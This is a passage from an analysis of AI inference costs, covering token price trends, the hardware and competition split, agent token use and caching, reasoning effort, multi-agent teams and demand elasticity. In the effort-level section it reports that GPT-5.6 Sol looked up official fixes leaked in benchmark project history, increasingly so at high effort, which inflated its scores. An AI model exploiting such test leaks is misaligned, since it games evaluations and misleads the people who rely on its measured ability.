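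The rate also depends on the score. On GPQA-Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. One possible reason is that developers of strong models make more use of distillation and of mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of token prices, reports that DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts computation about 18-fold. But models with very high scores appeared only partway through the period, so the 31-fold rate is based on fewer months of data and is unlikely to be a good guide to a whole year.

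### Hardware, algorithms and competition

A price can fall because chips get cheaper, because each answer takes less computation, or because sellers accept a smaller profit. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same model, so none can charge much more than the cost of the machines that run it. If open-weight prices fall more slowly than prices in general, the difference is a rough measure of how much competition has lowered prices.

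They then divided the open-weight rate by 1.43, on the assumption that the hardware cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30 percent a year (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). What remains is algorithmic progress in a broad sense, including better training data and distillation. Their figures for models on the price-performance frontier give this split, with shares on a logarithmic scale:

| Source of the fall | GPQA-Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
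|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold (70%) | 3.3-fold (48%) |
| Hardware | 1.43-fold (21%) | 1.43-fold (15%) |
| Competition | 1.15-fold (9%) | 2.5-fold (37%) |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The algorithmic factor is about 3 on both tests, but it depends on which models are included. With all open-weight models included, GPQA-Diamond prices fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the hardware gain alone would produce. The hardware factor of 1.43 is also uncertain. The title of its source, "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", implies a factor of 1.3, which would raise the algorithmic factor to about 3.5.

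The competition factor is the least certain, because the intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap heavily. Independent evidence suggests that competition did matter, though. Du finds that the pace of price cuts changed most sharply in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million input tokens. Between early 2023 and early 2026, OpenAI's market share fell from 65 to 34 percent. Nearly all the data in *The Price of Progress* come from after May 2024, so they may reflect a period of unusually intense price competition.

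Changes in margin alone can move prices a lot. Suppose a provider spends 40 cents to serve tokens that it sells for a dollar. If competition cuts its margin from 60 percent to 20 percent, the price drops to 50 cents. An observer who treated price as a measure of cost would report a twofold efficiency gain, even though the tokens still cost 40 cents to serve.

Du's best example is reasoning models. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and a few months later DeepSeek offered R1 for $0.55. Du infers that o1's high price reflected market power rather than cost, since otherwise nobody could have sold reasoning so cheaply at a profit. This inference assumes that DeepSeek made a profit and that R1 cost about as much to run as o1. If R1 was more efficient, that could explain some of the price gap.

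### Why token prices fall faster

Epoch AI had reported much larger falls in a 2025 analysis by Ben Cottier and colleagues. They chose thresholds, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA-Diamond, and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that met each one. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 had a better score at $0.12. On the fitted trend, the price of meeting that threshold fell 40-fold each year. Across six benchmarks, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

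The top of that range appears to come from GPT-4o and three cheaper models that matched its GPQA-Diamond score within seven months. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12, and extrapolating that trend to a full year gives the larger number. Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops were recent and might not persist.

The larger problem is that people buy tokens to complete tasks, and reasoning models use many more tokens per task. If the token price for a given score falls 40-fold, but the cheaper model needs eight times as many tokens to reach that score, the cost of the task falls only fivefold.

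This is one of three reasons that Gundlach and colleagues give for their lower estimates. The other two are that their data start in April 2024, which leaves out the market's first years, and include almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Nobody has worked out how much of the gap each reason explains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erol and colleagues that also measured the cost of solving problems. It found yearly falls of 24.5-fold and 3.2-fold on two sets of mathematics questions, much closer to the range Gundlach and colleagues found than to 900.

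Cost per task is a better measure of where efficiency gains go than a token-price index, because the index includes the saving on each token but not the extra tokens that use up that saving.

### The best result gets more expensive

While the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. The exact rates are uncertain because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models, but costs rose on all three.

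If last year's best run cost $1 and the price of the same result has since fallen fivefold, that result costs $0.20 today. If this year's best run costs five times as much as last year's, it costs $5, which would pay for 25 runs of last year's result. In general, the number of old runs you could buy for the price of one new run is the yearly fall in the price of a fixed result multiplied by the yearly rise in the price of the best run. Based on the ranges in the study, that number is between 15 and 180.

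In this example, efficiency and higher spending each contribute a factor of five. The number of operations grows faster than the cost. If a dollar buys 1.43 times as many operations after a year, a run that costs five times as much uses about seven times as many operations, unless the provider's margin has changed.

Developers used the whole efficiency gain on each record run and added money. If they had stored the gain, the best run would have cost no more than before, and the saving would have shown up as a lower bill or idle machines. At least part of the gain was useful, because each record run reached a score that no earlier model had reached. Some of the tokens in a record run may still be useless, and the fast price falls in the highest score band suggest that later models reach similar scores without many of them.

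This spending has diminishing returns, though. Among models on the price-performance frontier, GPQA-Diamond scores rose by 1.30 logits a year. At the same running cost, the rise was 0.68 logits a year, so about half of the progress was associated with higher spending. A model that starts at 50 percent would reach 79 percent after a year at the full rate, or 66 percent after a year at constant cost.

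The same regression gives the value of extra money at a given date. Each tenfold increase in running cost went with a gain of 0.57 logits (reading the price logarithm as base 10, which is what fits the study's other results). Starting again from 50 percent:

| Running cost | Score on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 85% |

These comparisons are between different models, so they don't prove that paying more caused the better scores. Part of the flattening also comes from the logit scale, which can never reach 100 percent.

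Some evidence also counts against the "half". Among the seven record-setting models alone, controlling for cost left the rate of progress on GPQA-Diamond unchanged, though seven models are too few to settle the matter. Higher spending also explained less of the progress on the other benchmarks. On mathematics, controlling for cost reduced the yearly gain only from 2.6 to 2.2 logits. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved the models' mathematics and programming without directly making them more expensive to run.

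The compute used for a record run could still be redirected to the cheaper models, which remain on sale, but that would only produce more of the work that models could already do last year.

Developers could also spend more on each answer. The median model on the GPQA-Diamond price-performance frontier cost 8 cents to run on the whole test, while OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. So rising costs per run don't mean developers have reached the limit of what they can afford. They could immediately spend a thousand times more on a few important questions, but the table suggests that an existing model might gain little from it.

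### GPT-5.5's price rise

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 at twice the token price of GPT-5.4. The price per million tokens rose from $2.50 to $5 for input and from $15 to $30 for output. OpenAI said the new model often got better results with fewer tokens and fewer retries, so the cost of a task might rise by much less than the token price.

OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, checked this against its own billing records. *GPT-5.5 Price Increase* (Summerville, 2026) covers users whose most-used model was GPT-5.4 before they switched to GPT-5.5, and compares three days of records from before the launch with four days from after it.

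| Prompt length (tokens) | Change in median answer length | Change in cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | +7% | +92% |
| 2,000 to 10,000 | +52% | +69% |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | −32% | +51% |
| 25,000 to 50,000 | −19% | +62% |
| 50,000 to 128,000 | −28% | +49% |
| Over 128,000 | −34% | +85% |

Actual costs therefore rose by 49 to 92 percent. Shorter answers don't seem to explain well why the increase stayed below 100 percent on long prompts, though Summerville credits them for it. At GPT-5.4's average rate, a request with a 60,000-token prompt cost about 4.4 cents, and the typical 188-token answer made up only 0.3 cents of that. Making the answer 28 percent shorter would save less than 2 percent of the bill. For prompts of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, answers got longer, yet the cost rose by only 69 percent.

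A change in caching is a more likely cause. Providers charge much less for input they have recently processed and stored. The average rates for long prompts were far below the list price for input, so these users must have been getting that discount on most of their text. If the cached share was higher in the second period, costs would have risen less than the list price did. A few very long answers could also move the average without affecting the median.

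The measure also gives the cost per token billed, not per finished job, so it would miss any saving if GPT-5.5 needed fewer attempts to complete a piece of work. The comparison leaves out everyone who stayed with GPT-5.4 because of the price. Even so, it shows that some customers moved to a better model within days of its release and accepted a much higher rate, although they had been using the older one for their work the week before.

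### List prices in December 2026

These are the latest listed prices for several current models, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Developer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Whether the top of the market has become more expensive depends on which models one compares. TestingCatalog, a site that covers AI products, reported at GPT-5.2's launch in December 2025 that the model cost $1.75 for input and $14 for output. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 4.6 times as much for input and 2.9 times as much for output. But OpenAI also sold a stronger version, GPT-5.2 Pro, for $21 and $168, and one of its price tables lists GPT-6 Astra as "GPT-6 Pro" and GPT-6 Sol as "GPT-6". If Astra is compared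 with GPT-5.2 Pro and Sol with GPT-5.2, the price of the Pro tier has fallen by 62 percent for input and 76 percent for output, while the ordinary tier costs slightly more for input and 29 percent less for output.

Du has a similar problem. Token prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, but don't fall steadily for flagships. However, Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A model whose price drops below $5 leaves the group, so the group's average can't fall below $5.

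Prices for the cheaper tiers fell in 2026. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol on a promotional rate, and in September it launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna at no more than half the price of their predecessors. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed those cuts to improvements in inference and caching.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same list prices, but OpenAI reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable at 5 percent of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). OpenAI chose the benchmark, and Fable's result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model. Even so, a twentyfold difference in cost shows that list prices are a poor guide to the cost of a task.

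The same launch is an exception to the trend of record scores costing more and more. Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, at less than a third of the cost. It also set a record on a test of scientific computing at less than a third of its predecessor's cost. Only part of this saving came from using fewer tokens, because OpenAI had also cut its ordinary token prices by 20 percent and its price for cached input by 60 percent. To bring the cost down to a third, token use must have fallen by at least 58 percent if the bill was all ordinary tokens, or at least 17 percent if it was all cached input. The cached share was probably large, because agents reread their history at every step.

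Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page shows a smaller step in the same direction, with better scores than Fable 5.1 at a price per token one-fifth lower. Two launches in late 2026 don't overturn a trend measured over 19 months, but they show that a developer can set a record and lower the price at the same time, as long as efficiency improves faster than the compute needed to set a record grows.

Sellers also change prices for reasons unrelated to efficiency. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs Fable up to 2.5 times as fast. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* page lists a million input tokens for Gemini 4 Argon at $2 if the customer can wait, $4 at the standard rate and $7.20 with priority. The standard rate was $2 until a promotion ended at the end of November. An index that measures efficiency by token prices would show it halving on December 1, although the model was the same.

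## Measurements of what reasoning and agents spend on each task

The cost of a job depends on how many tokens it uses as well as their price, and the number of tokens varies widely even for identical work. Bai and colleagues gave eight models the same 500 programming problems. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. A gap remained on the 230 problems that all eight models solved, so success on harder problems doesn't fully explain it. When a model repeated the same problem, its most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as its cheapest.

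### One coding task, call by call

Bai and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 31 model calls to repair a fault in Astropy, a software library for astronomers. The first call was mostly planning, so output was its largest cost. By the tenth, the model was reading a test file and writing a script to reproduce the fault, and the newly read text was the largest cost. Later calls ran tests and cleaned up files, and the last one wrote a summary. Across all 500 problems, the model used 30 percent of its calls to explore the code, 34 percent to make repairs and 17 percent to run tests.

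The table below uses invented figures for a similar run. An agent makes 40 calls. Each call starts with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions (the system prompt) and tool descriptions. The model then writes 300 tokens of hidden reasoning, which customers pay for but usually can't see in full, and 200 tokens of messages and tool calls. The tool returns 500 tokens. The model re-reads all of this text on every later call. A thousand tokens cost 1 unit as new input, 5 units as output and 0.1 units as cached input, which the provider has already processed and stored.

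| Part of the run | Tokens processed | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | 400,000 | 400 | 49.0 |
| Tool output | 390,000 | 390 | 56.6 |
| Hidden reasoning | 246,000 | 294 | 93.9 |
| Messages and tool calls | 164,000 | 196 | 62.6 |
| Total | 1,200,000 | 1,280 | 262.1 |

The run contains only about 50,000 tokens of distinct text. The other 96 percent of the total comes from re-reading.

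In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), reasoning made up 29 to 41 percent of the output of agents running Qwen and 46 to 68 percent for those running Gemma, both open-weight models. Tool calls usually made up most of the rest.

The tokens used by the system prompt and tool descriptions are harder to measure separately, but *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* gives a rough idea. It tested models on finding errors in the records of other agents' work. GPT-5.4 used about 6,000 tokens per run on its own, 11,100 inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 18,600 inside Claude Code. When DeepSeek-V3.2 moved into Claude Code, 98 percent of the additional tokens were input. Claude Code's instructions and repeated reading of the records probably account for much of that input.

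Agents also make more model calls when they fail a task. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-5 used up to half a million more tokens on the 100 problems that none of the eight models solved than on the problems that all of them solved, and Kimi-K2 used about two million more. This is probably because models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop.

### Why re-reading is cheap

A model computes intermediate results for each token it reads. These depend only on that token and the text before it, so they stay valid as long as the text up to that point doesn't change. A provider can store them and, on the next call, process only the new text. In the example, this cuts the bill by a factor of nearly five.

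Cached input still makes up 43 percent of the cheaper bill because there is so much of it. Bai and colleagues also found that in real runs, cached input was the largest cost in every phase of the work even though it was the cheapest kind of token.

*FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching lowers the price of repeated text without lowering the number of tokens. Token totals therefore exaggerate how much computation agents need. The 1.2 million tokens in the example cost about as much as 262,000 tokens of new input. Cached text still uses the provider's hardware, though, because the chips have to store and reread it.

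### What longer reasoning buys

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as agents on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service, for a total of 21,730 runs. In 36 cases, the same model and scaffold ran on the same benchmark at two effort settings. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them.

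That result is weaker than it sounds, because the 21 cases include ties and the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Newer models seem to make better use of the setting. In *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests agents that share a computer, higher effort helped five of ten models, made no significant difference to four and hurt one. The model it hurt, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5 to 3 percent because it got stuck in repetitive reasoning and ran out of steps. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), high effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered the score of the sixth, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 3.7 points. On tasks that called for initiative, Kimi concentrated on its assigned work and explored the shared workspace less, so it missed problems that nobody had assigned.

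Extra reasoning therefore usually improves quality somewhat, but often at a high cost. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) examined tasks that a model solved at every effort level. On a programming benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for these tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at a very high setting, and it made about twice as many calls. Across the eight models tested, the largest increase was 42-fold.

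Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money either. Without reasoning, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task and cost 4.6 times as much as it did at low effort, where it averaged 5.4 calls. Each call was simpler without reasoning, but the model reprocessed its history many more times.

Some of the apparent benefit of high effort came from a leak in the benchmark. The original version let agents read the project's history, which sometimes contained the official repair. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at very high effort. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at very high effort fell from 77 to 59 percent.

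Not all spending on easy tasks should be counted as overhead, because nobody knows beforehand which tasks are easy. When Sun and colleagues let models choose their own effort level from the task description, the results were not consistently better than random assignment. Customers can't tell afterwards which tasks were easy either, because a success doesn't show whether less reasoning would have been enough.

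### How much of the text is waste

In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to mark four kinds of waste in records of agents' work: repeated information, repeated requests for unchanged data, padding, and detours that seemed reasonable at the time but led nowhere. The model marked about 18 percent of output tokens as waste. Detours were the largest category for almost every model tested, and an agent can't avoid all of them in an unfamiliar setting.

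They then tested whether the marked text mattered by having the judge delete repetition and padding from Kimi K3's reasoning before the model chose its next action.

| Reasoning deleted | Success on software repair | Success on general tool use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding (41% and 46% of the reasoning) | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

This is good evidence that later steps don't need the deleted text, at least in software repair. But Kimi K3 wrote that text before the judge removed it. Repeating a plan may have helped the model write the useful sentences that followed, so a model trained never to repeat itself might do worse.

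The judge also missed a larger form of overhead, because a long path can be unnecessary even when each step is sensible. Raising Kimi K3's effort from low to high used 0.99 million more tokens and raised its success rate from 69.7 to 78.4 percent. Going from high to maximum used another 0.80 million tokens and brought no measurable improvement, yet the judge found nothing wrong with about two thirds of the reasoning at maximum effort. Similarly, when Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access, agents wrote much more as they tried to get around the problem, but the judge marked a smaller share of this output as waste because each attempt looked reasonable.

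Some waste comes from faults in the scaffold. Three of the scaffolds that Zeng and colleagues tested began programming tasks in the wrong Python environment, so the agents repeatedly tried and failed to load the software they needed. Correcting such a fault saves tokens and should only improve results.

### Several attempts and a checker

An agent can also try a task several times and keep the best answer. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the attempts are independent and a perfect checker recognises any correct answer. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of success is

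1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.4, at least one of five attempts succeeds 92 percent of the time, but five attempts use five times the compute of one. If the agent stops as soon as the checker accepts an answer, it makes 2.3 attempts on average.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which weakens the effect. If a model solves the same 40 percent of tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, its average success rate is also 0.4, but five attempts solve no more tasks than one.

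An imperfect checker limits the gain further. Suppose it accepts a share a of correct answers and a share b of wrong ones. The chance that it accepts any given attempt is q = pa + (1 − p)b, and the chance of ending with a correct answer is

(pa / q) × (1 − (1 − q)^k).

The second factor approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows, but pa / q doesn't change. With p = 0.4, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the checker accepts 36 correct answers and 12 wrong ones out of every 100 attempts. A quarter of the accepted answers are wrong, so success can't exceed 75 percent. The limit is much lower on hard tasks, where most attempts are wrong and the checker has more chances to accept a bad one.

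| Attempts allowed | p = 0.4, perfect checker | p = 0.4, imperfect checker | p = 0.05, perfect checker | p = 0.05, imperfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 92% | 72% | 23% | 14% |
| 20 | over 99% | 75% | 64% | 19% |

A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. At p = 0.4, 75 percent of the answers that one checker accepts are correct. Requiring approval from a second, independent checker with the same error rates raises this to 93 percent. If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes, the figure stays at 75 percent and the extra check adds only overhead. Language models seem to share many of their mistakes. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) cites a study in which nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

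Without a checker, an agent can take the most common answer among its attempts, but this fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) covers selection with and without a checker in one mathematical model. The model reproduces the experimental finding that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, which means that each further improvement of the same size multiplies the compute required.

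Programming suits repeated attempts because tests can check each one. Sun and colleagues ran each task at the lowest effort and repeated it at the highest only if it failed a check. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0 to 88.6 percent and cut its cost by 17 percent compared with always using the highest effort. But the comparison favours the two-step method, because it gets a second attempt and its check is the benchmark's own verdict, which is more reliable than anything most customers have.

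### Teams of agents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search and starts several sub-agents, each with its own history. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents, the system scored 90.2 percent higher than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal research test. For example, the system could find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing the companies among its sub-agents.

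Compared with a chat, Anthropic's agents typically used about four times as many tokens, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. The company thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. The 90.2 percent gain is therefore evidence that the whole system works, but not that several agents use tokens better than one would. Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for these systems because fewer of its tasks can run in parallel. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a blog post about the system, quotes the company's admission that early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question.

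Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two effects. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark. They kept prompts and tools the same throughout and gave each team roughly as many steps in total as a single agent. The table shows some of the results, with changes relative to the single agent's score.

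| Type of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents, because one can read company filings while another reads the news. Crafting an object in Minecraft is a short sequence of steps, and a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent.

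Averaged over all benchmarks and designs, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams need 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. They also found that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks, though office tasks are an exception. The losses on software repair are less certain than they appear in the table, because each of the eight models was tested on only 20 problems and the best team's deficit amounts to about two problems out of 160.

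Later studies also mostly find that teams of agents owe much of their advantage to extra compute. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Tran and Kiela found that, with the same amount of reasoning, one agent matched or beat several on questions that require linking facts. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of a long history. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the compute of a single agent only matched its score of 0.739. *PACE* (2026) reviews similar work, including a study of 23 models in which debate among agents often did no better than a majority vote with the same budget.

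### Scaffolds as a source of capability

The opposite view is that a scaffold brings out skill that a model already has. Davidson and colleagues argued this in 2023 in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They surveyed techniques such as better prompts, tools, scaffolds and choosing among several answers, and estimated how much training compute would bring the same improvement on a benchmark. Most techniques were equivalent to using more than five times as much training compute, and some to more than 20 times. At the recent growth rate of training runs, a fivefold increase takes about a year. The estimates depend heavily on the benchmark, and the models were much weaker than today's.

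Newer evidence partly supports this. Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds built for one kind of task with a general-purpose one, using the same models. The specialised scaffolds did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on software repair and 9 of 12 on reproducing scientific results. They also cost more in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so the extra spending was not all overhead. Runs in which agents checked their work with tools were 13 to 87 percent more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark, though this may be because agents that are close to a solution have more to check.

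On this view, efficiency gains that make inference cheaper go into more capable systems, though the owner could still redirect them. If the price of a fixed result falls fivefold in a year, the budget that paid for one attempt now pays for five. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, five attempts raise the success rate from 40 to 92 percent with a perfect checker, or to 72 percent with the imperfect one above. At the same rate of price decline, a team of agents that uses 15 times as many tokens as a chat would cost as much as today's chat after about 1.7 years.

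But better models can make a scaffold less valuable. In Anthropic's tests, upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget. Kim and colleagues' 45 percent threshold also implies that teams of agents lose their advantage on a given task as models improve. A scaffold may therefore provide an ability at first and become overhead once a new model has that ability on its own.

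### How much engineers can trim

Replacing repeated reasoning with ordinary software can greatly reduce the number of tokens agents generate. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a production alarm-handling system whose agents had been writing new code for each alarm. Giving them ready-made tools cut average output from about 15,000 tokens per alarm to 6,200. Most of the reduction was in code written by the sub-agents.

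Another method is to send easier steps to a smaller model. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) suggests using Sol to plan a change to a program and the cheaper Luna to write and test it. OpenAI gives no separate figure for the saving, but at December 2026 list prices, the current Luna costs a twentieth as much per token as the current Sol. If Sol did a fifth of the work and Luna did the rest with the same number of tokens, the bill would be 24 percent of what it would be with Sol alone. The saving shrinks if Luna needs more attempts or Sol has to correct its mistakes.

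Shortening the history is less straightforward because it interferes with caching. Suppose the agent in the 40-call example deletes its first ten exchanges, about 10,000 tokens, just before call 31. The stored results for everything after the deleted text no longer match, so the provider has to process that text again at full price. This adds 16 units to the cost of call 31 and saves only 1 unit on each of the nine remaining calls, so the total bill rises. Without caching, the same deletion would have saved 100 units. With caching, it saves money only if at least 17 calls follow call 31. Trimming the history therefore suits very long runs, or runs about to exceed the amount of text the model can take in.

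### Which additions are overhead

The clearest overhead is work that better engineering would remove without affecting the result, such as retries caused by a faulty scaffold. Raising Kimi K3's effort from high to maximum is also overhead on the tasks that Zeng and colleagues used. Teams of agents are overhead on step-by-step tasks, where they use more compute and do worse, and so are extra models that check work but repeat each other's mistakes. Moderate reasoning, reliable tests and teams on work that divides naturally improve results, so they are not overhead even when they use many tokens.

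Cutting wasteful text would save fairly little. If the agent in the 40-call example cut 18 percent of its output and no longer had to re-read it, the bill would fall by about 11 percent. If tool output also shrank in proportion, the saving would be about 15 percent.

Lower effort and fewer agents could save much more, but only where they are enough for the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's cost on easy programming tasks would have fallen by 78 percent if someone had known in advance to choose low effort. The two-step method that Sun and colleagues tested works without that knowledge. Across eight models, its median saving on programming was 15.5 percent compared with always using top effort.

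## Data on how buyers respond to cheaper AI

A company that trims its agents' token use can keep the savings or spend them on running more agents. If most buyers spend them, cheaper AI won't free many machines. When providers pass on an efficiency gain in full, total compute use rises only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. Evidence on this elasticity now comes from price differences between sellers, a large discount and companies' payment records.

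### Different prices for the same model

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) has the most careful estimate so far of the price elasticity of demand for AI. The estimate uses daily prices and token counts from OpenRouter, the marketplace behind the GPT-5.5 billing comparison. The paper also includes usage records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but the estimate doesn't use them.

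Simply comparing prices with sales would be misleading, because better models cost more and also attract more customers. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by studying open-weight models, which different companies sell at different prices. The researchers fitted

log(tokens) = −e × log(price) + controls,

where each of the 32,539 observations is one seller of one model on one day. The controls include the seller's speed and the length of text it accepts. The table shows the elasticity e from three versions of the comparison.

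| What the comparison holds fixed | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Date and model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each model on each date, and each seller of each model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first version mixes models of different quality, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. The last version uses only changes in a seller's price relative to other sellers of the same model. Its standard error gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true value could be above or below 1.

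Demirer and colleagues nevertheless see little room for a short-run Jevons paradox across the whole market. At an elasticity of 1.11, a seller that cuts its price by 10 percent sells about 12 percent more tokens. But some of its new customers were already buying the same model from another seller. If every seller cut its price by 10 percent, those customers would have no reason to switch, and sales would rise only through additional use. The elasticity for the whole market must therefore be lower than that for one seller, which is barely above 1.

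The estimate may also overstate how much customers care about price. OpenRouter lets them leave the choice of seller to its software, which takes price into account, so part of the measured response is automatic. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many at startups, while Azure's are probably more established. Over half of Azure's customers used only one model in a given month, and most of those that used several still did over 90 percent of their work with one.

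Data on day-to-day price changes can't show how buyers respond over longer periods. Demirer and colleagues accept that the Jevons paradox could hold over those periods, which would fit the rapid growth in token use.

In the recent studies of rented cloud computers that Hull and Sattath cite, only one category of large customers had an elasticity above 1. If providers passed on a tenfold efficiency gain, the average elasticities of about 0.5 to 0.94 would leave compute use at 32 to 87 percent of its old level. With the 2013 estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's service, compute use would rise 58 percent. The 2013 estimate may be the better comparison because the cloud market was young then, as the AI market is now.

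### Better models at a similar price

Falling prices also change which models people buy. The lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell roughly a thousandfold in about two years. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that the average price OpenRouter's customers paid in 2025 stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens.

Customers moved to better models during 2025. The median model they used, weighted by tokens, scored 0.30 in January and 0.44 by the end of the year on an Artificial Analysis index that combines eight benchmarks of model ability. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, also discusses these figures. An excerpt in the newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger* describes firms as "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall".

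If providers' margins stayed the same, a flat price per token means the average token cost as much to serve at the end of the year as at the start. Customers spent the whole saving per token on better models, and also bought more tokens. This is like the more expensive model in the invented company's accounts, and it is useful work to the extent that customers needed the extra ability.

Many customers didn't need the best model. In December 2025, about 90 percent of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less, while the best available model scored above 0.7. Customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimisation.

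When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model released the same month, seemed to add to total use without displacing its rivals. So did xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which was free on a popular coding app. These launches suggest that better models mostly replace older ones while cheap models bring new work, but the only evidence is a change in trend within 20 days of each launch. A large new customer arriving in the same weeks could also have caused that change.

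Other data cast some doubt on the flat average. YipitData, a market research company, found that the effective price of tokens fell 39 percent in the second half of 2025, and 44 percent on OpenRouter. Both findings could be right, because Demirer and colleagues tracked input and output prices separately and couldn't see caching discounts. As agents reread more cached text, the average price of all tokens can fall even if the list prices of the models in use don't change.

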